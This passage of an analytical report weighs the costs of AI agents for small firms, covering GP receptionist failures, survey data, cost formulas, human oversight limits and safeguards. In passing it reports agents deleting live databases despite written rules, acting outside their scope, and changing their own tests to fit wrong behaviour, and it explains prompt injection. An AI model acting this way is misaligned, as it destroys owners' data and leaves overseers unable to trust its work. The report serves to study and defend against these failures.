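*AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that a 71-year-old stroke survivor said she tried five times to book an appointment through an AI receptionist. The stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. The system couldn't understand her, and it told her to turn off speakerphone, which she needed because she could use only one hand. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system.

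GP surgeries are independent businesses, though often larger than the plumbing company. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, mentions one with eight receptionists for more than 16,600 patients. The woman's surgery lost her as a patient and didn't get her back. It had no easy way for callers the system couldn't understand to reach a person.

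The surgeries also had no good way to notice such failures. Healthwatch Doncaster describes another patient who was in serious pain and ended up in tears because the system kept repeating itself. It told her to go to hospital, and she hung up. The surgery would record her call as answered. Complaints figures also miss patients who leave for another practice, and almost no surgery counts the callers who give up.

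QuantumLoopAI, which makes Emma, says that callers can always ask to speak to a person and that over nine in ten patients have noticed an improvement. That may be true of most patients but leave out those who hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster found that many younger patients liked the system and acknowledges that people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong. Its report is therefore good evidence of how these failures stay hidden, but not of how common they are.

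Many of the problems came from settings. A surgery can choose how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person and list phone numbers that always bypass the system. Several surgeries did not know they could change these settings.

Errors can use up an agent's savings even when staff notice them. Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* describes a visit to a west London surgery that received 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of its last six new receptionists. Its AI phone system, Emma, ended the morning rush on the phones but recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". When a caller asked for medication, Emma did not ask which one, so a receptionist had to phone back. Patients learned how to get past the system to a person, and the queues returned. The surgery gave notice to end the contract, even though it had tried a test number, trained its staff and consulted other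 practices before buying the system.

Losses that become public are probably more dramatic than the typical loss. A firm that undercharges for three months may never find out, and has little reason to announce it if it does. Anthropic's office shop is a rare documented case of pricing errors, and it came to light because Anthropic was studying the agent.

Bookkeeping errors can be even harder to notice. Suppose the plumbing company buys a $3,000 boiler to install for a customer, and an agent records it as equipment the firm will keep. The books still balance, because the two sides of the entry match, but the firm's profit looks almost $3,000 too high. The owner might pay too much tax or give a bonus she cannot afford, and the mistake might go unnoticed until an accountant reviews the year's books.

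### Surveys of "rogue" agents

Several companies have surveyed large organisations about agents that misbehaved. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) covers a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. In the UK, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% worldwide. Of the UK respondents, 68% said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent, and only 49% could provide a record of what an agent had done.

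Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells software for governing AI and a tool that builds agents, so it benefits when companies worry about agents they can't control. The respondents probably didn't work at small firms, since an earlier Dataiku survey covered only organisations with annual revenue above $500 million, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* reports that the earlier survey had 75 UK respondents. With a sample of that size, a result of 53% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The UK rate would still be above the global one, but by an uncertain amount.

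Other surveys produce very different numbers. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of their organisations, but only 29% reported a measurable effect. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) found that 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent. Rubrik, which sells tools for monitoring agents, supported that research.

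The figures probably range from 31% to 98% in large part because the surveys counted different things. For example, an agent that opens the wrong folder has acted out of scope but might not have affected a customer.

These percentages show the share of organisations that had at least one incident, not the rate at which agents make errors. That share depends heavily on how much the agents do. Suppose a large company's agents handle a million tasks a year, and about four tasks in a million cause a disruptive incident. The company has a 98% chance of at least one incident that year. At the same rate, the plumbing company, with 12,000 tasks a year, has a chance of about 5%. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that incidents are common at large organisations, but an owner can't use them to predict what to expect from her own agent.

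### The cost model

An owner can make her own estimate with a simple formula. For an average task:

net gain = s − c − e[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

The firm saves s by having the agent do the task and pays c to check the work. The agent's error rate is e. The check catches a share d of the errors, and each one it catches costs r to repair. Each error it misses costs L.

Suppose the agent saves twelve minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time on each request, so s = $6. It gets 2% of requests wrong, and an uncaught error costs $400 on average, counting refunds, wasted visits and lost customers. If nobody checks the work, c and d are both zero, and the result is:

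6 − 0.02 × 400 = −$2

The firm loses $2 on every request, even though the agent gets 98% of them right. Now suppose an employee spends four minutes checking each request, at a cost of $2. She catches 80% of the errors and repairs each for $10:

6 − 2 − 0.02 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 400) = $2.24

| Error rate | Check | Net gain per task | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | −$2.00 | −$2,000 |
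| 2% | $2, catches 80% | $2.24 | $2,240 |
| 2% | $2, catches 40% | −$0.88 | −$880 |
| 0.5% | None | $4.00 | $4,000 |
| 0.5% | $2, catches 80% | $3.56 | $3,560 |

A check can be worse than its cost suggests if it gives the owner confidence but catches few errors. At a 2% error rate, the $2 check has to catch just over half of the errors for the firm to break even. With a better agent, whose error rate is below about 0.64%, the check costs more than it saves on an average request, so the owner has a sensible reason to stop checking everything.

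She can do better by checking only the requests where a mistake would be expensive. The $400 figure is an average, so suppose that 18 of the 20 errors a month cost $50 each and two cost $3,550 each. If the two expensive errors always fall among 100 requests about refunds or gas work, and the other 18 fall elsewhere, the firm could check only those 100. With the same 80% success rate, its gain would rise from $2,240 to about $3,460 a month. This works only if she knows in advance which requests are dangerous. If the agent labelled a reported gas smell as a routine enquiry, it would go unchecked.

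The saving s is easy to overestimate because it has to allow for subscription fees and the time spent setting up and maintaining the agent. One practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that she could employ a full-time member of staff for the price of the AI receptionist. The watchdog also concluded that reading the system's output, reporting faults and checking the corrections is realistically a full-time job. NHS North East London (2026) warns practices that their phone supplier may charge extra for forwarding calls to an outside AI receptionist.

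On the other hand, the formula overstates the cost of the agent's errors if the people it replaces make mistakes too. Suppose the plumbing company's staff mishandle 1% of requests, at the same $400 each. The agent then adds only one percentage point of errors, and even without checks the firm gains $2 a request instead of losing $2. An agent may also answer enquiries that nobody would otherwise have picked up, so the comparison should include the calls that staff now miss. At one surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster visited, patients' most common complaint before the surgery introduced an AI receptionist was that they couldn't get through on the phone.

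An error also costs more the longer it goes unnoticed. An outdated price loses the firm $15 on the first tap repair, but it will cause hundreds of errors if nobody notices it. A firm can better estimate the cost of a repeated error by multiplying the loss per task by the number of tasks the agent will handle before someone finds the problem. Finding it in a week instead of six months reduces the loss by about 96%, even if the agent doesn't improve.

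### Why the average misleads

The formula works well for small losses that happen often, because they even out over a year. It is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends in something like the PocketOS deletion. The chance of at least one such disaster in 12,000 tasks is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 70%

A disaster that seems very unlikely on any one request is therefore likely to happen within the year. A trial period offers little protection. The plumbing company would have about a 74% chance of getting through a three-month trial, or 3,000 tasks, without a disaster, and the owner might then reasonably conclude that the agent was safe.

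Suppose each disaster costs $20,000. Spread over 10,000 tasks, this adds only $2 to the average cost of a task, so the firm's gain falls from $2.24 to $0.24. It still expects to make $2,880 a year from the agent. But no actual year looks like that:

| Disasters in the year | Chance | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Gain of $26,880 |
| One | 36% | Gain of $6,880 |
| Two or more | 34% | Loss of at least $13,120 |

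A company with a thousand such agents could expect roughly the average result, but the plumbing company has only one. If it has $10,000 in the bank, a bad year could close it before good years make up for the loss. Even a year with one disaster might close it if the $20,000 bill arrives in February, before the agent has saved much.

The one-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration, and in practice an owner can't measure it. If the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a disaster, she can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, she would expect 12 disasters a year. She can learn more by checking what the agent is able to do, because an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, however it behaves.

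The chance of a disaster depends as much on the agent's access as on how many tasks it handles. An agent with read-only access to a price list might run for decades without causing one, while an agent with a powerful token might cause one the first time a login fails.

### Whether small firms are worse placed

A small firm has less money to absorb a loss, and often has no usable backup. It may also depend on a few customers. If one landlord provides 15% of the plumbing company's income, an agent that keeps charging him full price could drive him away, and the firm would lose more than a month's revenue each year. Losing a customer of that size would have little effect on a large company's revenue.

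Small firms also have less influence over suppliers. Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion and got a public reply. An owner who doesn't know which company stores her data would take longer to ask for help, and her supplier might not have a copy of it.

But a small firm has the advantage of giving an agent fewer chances to go wrong. In a year, a firm with 100 requests a month would have about an 11% chance of a disaster that happens once in 10,000 requests, compared with 70% for the plumbing company. A small firm also has fewer agents to keep track of. Mascellino reports that 47% of the organisations in the Cequence survey lacked a reliable list of their agents, and that 54.5% needed hours of manual work to detect and contain one that had acted outside its scope. The plumbing company's owner has one agent and can turn it off as soon as she sees a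 problem.

She also knows her customers. If the landlord's bill is 10% higher, she may recognise the mistake from his name and the total, without checking any record of the agent's actions. The landlord can also phone her directly, and probably will. In the Cequence survey, only seven of the 202 organisations said they usually first heard about an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner, but at a small firm, customers may be the main source of warnings.

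A small firm can rely on customers to report an agent's errors only when they notice them and care enough to complain. It can't rely on them to report being charged too little, and new customers may call another plumber instead of complaining. Small firms are therefore probably better placed than large ones to catch a mistake with a regular customer, but less able to survive a rare and expensive one.

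## Why supervision by a non-specialist misses errors

Regular customers may report some of an agent's mistakes, but somebody at the firm has to find the rest. That takes oversight, meaning a person's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. An approval gate like the one in Anthropic's package for small firms catches a mistake only if the owner recognises it.

### What oversight requires

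To oversee an agent, a person needs to see what it did, know what it should have done, have time to look, and be able to stop or undo its work. The owner of the twelve-person plumbing company meets some of these conditions much better than others.

A business owner who isn't a specialist can read the agent's messages, bookings and refunds, because they are in plain English. But she can't read the scaffold, the code and instructions around the model, so she can't tell how the agent would handle a kind of enquiry that hasn't come up yet. She also doesn't know which cases nobody has tested. If every customer last month was a homeowner, she can't tell from a month of good replies how the agent would handle a landlord.

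The supervisor is the best judge of what the agent should have done, because she knows the firm's prices and customers better than any engineer. However, she has to remember the right rule while reading a reply that looks fine. For example, a $140 quote for a tap repair looks normal even if the agent has left out a landlord's discount. To catch the error, she would have to notice the landlord's name and remember that the discount applies.

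Finding time to check the agent's work is hard for an owner who got it to save time. Checking 1,000 requests a month at four minutes each takes about 67 hours. If a member of staff would otherwise spend twelve minutes on each request, the agent saves 200 hours a month, and checking takes up a third of that.

She can turn the agent off in seconds, but only once she knows something is wrong. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. She can move a wrong booking, but she can't easily undo a price that was too low after the customer has paid.

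### How far knowledge of the business helps

Some evidence suggests that an owner's knowledge of the task matters more than technical training. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model rated how well each user understood the task, based on the transcript. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which rules the accounts had to follow. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

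Verified success meant that the model classified the session as a success and found firm evidence, such as passed tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. A silent error can leave all of this evidence in place. If the plumbing company's owner tried two enquiries on her new agent and wrote "perfect, thanks", the session might count as a success even though the agent would overcharge the landlord. The study therefore supports the idea that people who know their subject can get software built, but it doesn't measure whether they notice when the software is wrong.

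Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested that more directly. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. Each reviewed eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales, explained in plain English. A highlighted note warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate its method in their own words. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

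The reviewers caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws serious enough to cause a bad decision. Many of the flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and half the reviewers didn't notice. Most also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, which marketers know is important.

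The reviewers were better at criticising what was written than at noticing what was missing. The plumbing company may therefore miss the most likely faults, which are omissions, such as leaving out the landlord's discount or the rule about gas work.

Virk and Liu then gave 18 more people analyses set out in clear steps. Eight of nine noticed the pricing flaw with this layout, but only four of nine did when each step also listed alternative methods. These groups are small. Statistical methods are also less familiar to marketers than tap repairs are to a plumber, so the owner would probably do better than the reviewers when checking a single quote. But she would be in much the same position as them when reading an agent's monthly report on which jobs make money.

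### Automation bias

People also tend to trust a system because it is usually right, which researchers call automation bias. This is sensible to some extent. If the plumbing company's agent gets 98% of requests right, someone who reads all fifty replies in a day will find one mistake on average, and none on more than a third of days, so reading every reply soon feels like a waste of time.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people supervise a coding agent. They gave six short tasks each to 36 people who knew some of the programming language Python. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, test it, edit it or question the agent before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that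 the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

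Few of the failures happened because participants did no extra checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but many checks could not have exposed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

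A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop is consistent with a long line of research showing that people monitor reliable automated systems less closely.

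A success rate of 39% would be too low for the plumbing company, which in the earlier cost example had to catch just over half of the errors to break even. The comparison is rough because the researchers planted the defects, success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and reading a quote for a tap repair is easier than finding a fault in code.

The record of an agent's steps can also create false trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web, each with 12 participants from a large technology company. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another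 participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty. The participants' explanation is still plausible, because an agent that looks up the customer, then the price, then the calendar has followed a sensible process even if the price is out of date.

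Better agents may make people less watchful, but the firm can still benefit. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and its error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, but the owner relaxes so much that she catches 10% of errors instead of 40%. The number she misses still falls from 12 a month to between four and five, so her reduced attention cancels only part of the improvement. The danger is greater with rare disasters, because months of good work give her no practice at recognising one.

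### Approval fatigue

An approval gate puts each action in front of the owner, but it doesn't guarantee the owner's attention. People who have to approve one action after another may start to consent without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment and had to approve or refuse the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

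Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why most testers approved a dangerous command near the start. They may have trusted the agent from the beginning, or not understood the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that the danger was recognisable.

The testers had less at stake than an owner does, because the code was not their own. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace manual approval with that automated check as the default. And a request to refund $400 to a customer she knows would be much easier for a plumbing company's owner to understand than a computer command is for most people. Her rate could therefore be well above 13.6%. But if the agent asked about every request, she would reach fifty by the end of the first day.

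Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They may give plans more thought because plans come up less often and describe something they care about.

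Agents can also waste a supervisor's attention. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which models asked needless questions on 82% to 93% of clear requests. One agent, told to send the draft addressed to Sam, asked which draft the user meant, although there was only one. An owner who answers twenty such questions in a morning is likely to read the next one less carefully, even if it concerns something urgent, such as a gas leak. The developer agents in τ^τ-bench had the opposite fault and asked hardly any questions.

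Many users turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off its requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites another Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% for the most experienced users. They also interrupted the agent more often, as the rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

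Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving each action and step in when something looks wrong. This can work well if they can recognise trouble as it happens. A programmer watching code appear on a screen has some chance of doing so. The plumbing company's owner is usually at a customer's house while her agent works, and a silent error wouldn't look wrong even if she were watching.

### What happened with spreadsheets

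Business people without technical training have been writing spreadsheets for decades. A spreadsheet formula that calculates a price or a tax bill is a small program, and often only its author ever checks it. Spreadsheets are therefore the closest precedent for agents that owners build themselves.

Panko (2016) reviews several decades of research in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 people working alone, 3.9% of spreadsheet cells contained an error. The chance of at least one error grows with the length of a chain of cells, as it does with the number of steps an agent takes. If the errors are independent, a chain of 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a chain of 100 cells has a 98% chance. Audits, mostly by commercial auditors, found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets.

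How much these errors matter is less clear. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper about spreadsheets in financial reporting, cites two professional auditors' estimate that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". But KPMG audited 22 spreadsheets and found errors that would matter to decision makers in 91% of them. Auditors may also see mostly large and complicated spreadsheets. Since businesses have survived these errors, many must be small or caught before they do harm.

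People who build spreadsheets rarely suspect how often they make errors. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had business students build a two-year income forecast. Those working alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. In a second experiment, students became more confident as they worked, probably because they had found and fixed some mistakes. Similarly, an owner who watches a coding agent correct several faults could easily conclude that few remain.

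Working in groups and being told about past error rates both helped. In the first experiment, 27% of the spreadsheets built by groups of three contained errors. In the second, which had only 55 students, Panko told some of them what share of earlier participants had got each task wrong. The share who got both of their spreadsheets right rose from 7% to 25%, which still left three-quarters with at least one error.

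Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, found that checking every cell was the only method researchers had shown to work for finding errors, and even then a person working alone caught only about half of them. Most people just look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after a popular cold remedy that doesn't work. He still recommends it because it takes little effort, but not relying on it alone. Reading through an agent's replies at the end of the day is much the same kind of check.

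The same pattern appears among people who use AI to write programs. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to an AI, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar views of the code's quality, including that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems. Yet about 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only people who said they never did were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they couldn't understand the code. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a warning won't help an owner much if she can't act on it.

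In some ways, an error in a spreadsheet is less dangerous than an error in an agent. A spreadsheet gives the same answer whenever it has the same numbers, so a check of a formula remains valid, but an agent may treat the same enquiry differently tomorrow. Someone also has to read a spreadsheet's result and decide what to do, whereas an agent can send the quote, take the booking and issue the refund by itself. And a person can't check an agent's instructions one by one, as they could check cells, because a rule on one line can change how the model applies a rule on another.

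The comparison with spreadsheets is also unfair to agents in some respects. Spreadsheet authors often leave out a number or point a formula at the wrong cell, and a model is less likely to make such slips. An owner can also test an agent with a hundred invented enquiries in an afternoon. The 3.9% error rate therefore doesn't carry over to agents, but the overconfidence and the weakness of casual checks probably do, because they come from the people doing the checking.

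### When one model writes the agent, the tests and the explanation

Someone who builds a spreadsheet at least knows what each formula is meant to do. If a coding agent builds the plumbing company's agent, the same model may write the instructions, the tests and the summary for the owner of how the agent works. In that case, nobody at the firm understands the agent independently of the model that built it.

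An independent check works because two people seldom make the same mistake. Suppose the builder has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a rule, and a tester who reads the rule independently also has a 10% chance. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will get it wrong only 1% of the time. If the tests are based on the builder's own understanding, the chance of an undetected mistake stays close to 10%.

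A model that never learned about the landlord's discount will therefore write tests that miss the overcharge. If the owner asks whether every quote follows the firm's rules, the model will probably answer yes, since the quotes follow every rule it learned. The working agent, the passed tests and the answer all come from the same misunderstanding, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Some developer agents in τ^τ-bench went further and changed their tests to fit the wrong behaviour.

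People commonly leave the checking to the AI that did the work. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blogs, forum discussions and similar sources, found that the practice was widespread and that it produced people who could build software but not debug it. Dissanayake and colleagues also saw one participant ask the coding agent to write tests and then run them, and another tell it to handle any unusual cases. They point out that such tests can be useful if the person understands what they cover and leave out. Non-specialists usually don't have that understanding.

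A clearer explanation from the agent may even make supervision worse. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed each requirement of a task and marked whether the agent had met it. They based the marks on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete got a green tick. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12.

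Participants' confidence changed more. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 before. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large, but with so few participants the true effect could be close to zero.

The plumbing company has some information that the model didn't write. The bank statement shows what customers paid, the plumbers know which visits they made, and the landlord knows what he agreed with the owner. Each of these can expose an error, but only if someone compares it with the agent's work.

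### Accountants, mechanics and other work that owners can't check

Owners already depend on people whose work they can't judge. The plumbing company's owner signs tax returns she couldn't have prepared, and her staff drive vans whose brakes she has never inspected. Her customers can't tell whether she has installed a boiler safely. It may therefore seem unreasonable to ask more of an agent than of an accountant, mechanic or plumber.

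People who hire gas fitters, mechanics or accountants rely on much more than their own inspection. Gas work often requires a licence, which means that someone able to judge the work has tested the person who does it. A mechanic who does bad repairs in a small town loses customers. An accountant who makes a costly mistake may have to pay for it. These safeguards are imperfect, and drivers sometimes pay for repairs they didn't need. But the safeguards give workers a reason to be careful when the customer can't check the work.

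An agent the owner built last month has no licence and no other customers she could ask about it. It also loses nothing when it makes a mistake. The company that sold her the tool has a reputation to protect, but that reputation depends on how the tool works in general and hardly at all on how her agent treats one landlord. Whether the company would have to pay for a loss is a separate legal question.

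The comparison works better for agents that a firm gets ready-made or has a local consultant build. If thousands of firms use the same workflow for chasing invoices, some of them will probably notice a common fault and complain. A consultant has a reputation to protect and may be available to help when something breaks. Either kind of agent may still be built without knowledge of the firm's unwritten rules, but the owner isn't the only person with a reason to find mistakes.

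Many small firms leave their books to a part-time bookkeeper with no formal qualification, and this usually works. A good bookkeeper remembers a landlord's discount after hearing about it once and asks when an invoice looks odd. She also handles far fewer transactions than an agent can, so a misunderstanding affects fewer entries before the accountant reviews the books.

An agent has one advantage over a bookkeeper because its control code can record every action it takes. The owner may not have the time or knowledge to use that record, but she could pay someone else to examine it, as she already pays an accountant to check the bookkeeper's work.

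## Safeguards a firm without specialists can run

An owner who won't recognise every error can still arrange the work to prevent some errors and limit the damage from the worst ones. Experienced teams do this too. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial and surveyed people behind 86 such systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

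These teams had engineers, and the researchers found many of the teams through their own professional networks. The study also covers only agents that reached users, so it can't show that the limits caused their success. But the twelve-person plumbing company could still adopt many of the same limits.

### Fixing the order of the steps

A workflow leaves the model fewer decisions to get wrong. If the plumbing company's model only labelled each enquiry, ordinary code could look up the price, subtract any discount in the customer's record and fill in the reply. The model couldn't leave out the landlord's discount because it wouldn't calculate the price.

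The agent could still choose the wrong label for a message, which is dangerous if the customer smells gas. A fixed rule in the code can send the emergency number and alert a person whenever a message contains "gas" or "carbon monoxide", whatever its label. The rule will raise false alarms, for instance when someone wants a gas cooker moved. It will also miss a customer who writes that the kitchen stinks of rotten eggs, until somebody adds that phrase.

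Omran and colleagues divide the work similarly in their design for processing invoices. Fixed conditions detect known errors without using a model, so the same invoice always gets the same result. A model helps only with corrections that depend on context.

The main drawback of a workflow is that requests outside its planned paths go to a person. This matters little for a firm that mostly gives quotes and takes bookings, but it is a serious limitation for a firm whose requests are all different.

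### Limits on access and spending

Several of the teams Pan and colleagues studied gave agents read-only access, or the same permissions as the employee using them. The plumbing company's agent could read the price list but not change it, and could add bookings but not delete them. It could open only the record of the customer it was dealing with.

These limits matter more because strangers write part of what the agent reads. The model receives the owner's instructions and the customer's message as one text, so it has no dependable way to tell which parts to obey. A stranger can therefore write something in a message, a supplier's invoice or a web page that the model treats as an instruction from the firm. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions helps, but nobody can test it against every possible wording.

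A limit in the surrounding software works even if a message fools the model. Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals in Utah, had outside testers attack its system. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the testers found potential weaknesses under hostile use, but hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

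An agent's spending needs a total limit as well as a limit on each payment. If the agent may refund up to $50 at a time, a hundred refunds overnight would cost $5,000. With a daily limit of $200, the firm could lose at most $600 from Friday to Sunday. The payment service or the control code has to enforce both limits, since PocketOS's written rule against destructive actions didn't stop its agent. A monthly cap on model fees also protects the firm if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

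Setting this up might take a few hours, and staff would have to handle larger refunds. The owner can check the result without reading any code. In a test copy of the system, she tells the agent to delete an invented customer and refund $500, and both attempts should fail.

### Approval and undo

Reid and colleagues explain that the software running an agent's loop can include approval checkpoints. A checkpoint there is safer than one written into the agent's instructions, because the model can't skip it. The plumbing company should require approval for refunds above $50, quotes for gas work, price changes, messages to many customers at once and anything that is hard to reverse. It shouldn't require approval for every reply, because people who are asked to approve too much tend to stop checking carefully.

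If one request in ten needs approval, the owner or her office manager will see about five a day. The approval screen should show what the customer paid, what the agent wants to do and which rule applies. If nobody answers, the agent should do nothing. The approval step can't catch a gas job that the agent didn't label as one.

Backups help a firm recover from other errors, such as deleted customer records. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. To avoid this, the plumbing company should export its customer list and calendar every night to an account the agent can't reach. It would then lose at most a day's changes, or about fifty requests. Somebody should also restore a copy every few months to check that nothing is missing.

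Delaying some actions can make them reversible. If refunds go out at five o'clock rather than immediately, the owner has until then to cancel a wrong one. A firm should also test changes to the agent in a separate copy of the system. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs a pilot of AI acne prescriptions, requires testing to be kept separate from live systems. Replit's agent deleted live records because it lacked that separation.

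### Handover and records

Some requests should go straight to a person. In a separate Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, the AI must hand over any patient who shows signs such as suicidality or severe side effects, or who asks for a human, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The plumbing company's agent could hand over reports of a gas smell or flooding, complaints, threats to sue and any request for a person. Callers to some British GP surgeries struggled to reach anyone, so the agent should transfer customers the first time they ask for a person.

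Handovers take staff time. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI passed 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those handovers overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. At the same rates, the plumbing company's staff would handle 280 of its 1,000 monthly requests, including 87 that the agent could have handled. At twelve minutes each, those 87 would take more than 17 hours. That handover rate is reasonable for medicine but probably too high for minor plumbing problems such as dripping taps.

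A log of each message, lookup and action lets the owner find out why a customer got a wrong quote and how many others got one, though it doesn't prevent errors by itself. Checking the log against other records is more useful than reading it from start to finish. For example, if the bank statement shows tap repairs at $140 and the current price is $155, the owner has found an old price without having to spot it in a conversation.

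### Review by a second model

A second model can read every reply for very little money, but it judges them much more accurately when it also has the source material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three reviewing models with and without the source for the text they were checking. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the model flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. The reviewers scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a reviewer didn't make up for a missing source.

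In one case, a customer asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answering system output an answer stating that its documents didn't give a cost. A reviewer that received only this answer checked it three times and found no fault. When the reviewer also received the documents, it pointed to a price range per square foot in them.

The plumbing company's reviewer therefore needs the price list, the customer's record and the written rules. It doesn't need everything, since Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved nearly all of its value for finding errors. They also found that feedback from an uninformed reviewer can make work worse. In a test of following instructions, a system met 84% of its requirements at first and 70% after revising on the advice of a reviewer that hadn't seen the requirements. It met 87% when told only to revise.

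Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the reviewer's ability may matter more than whether it differs from the writer. A cheap outside model did no better than the model that wrote the material.

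The best models also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with this formula:

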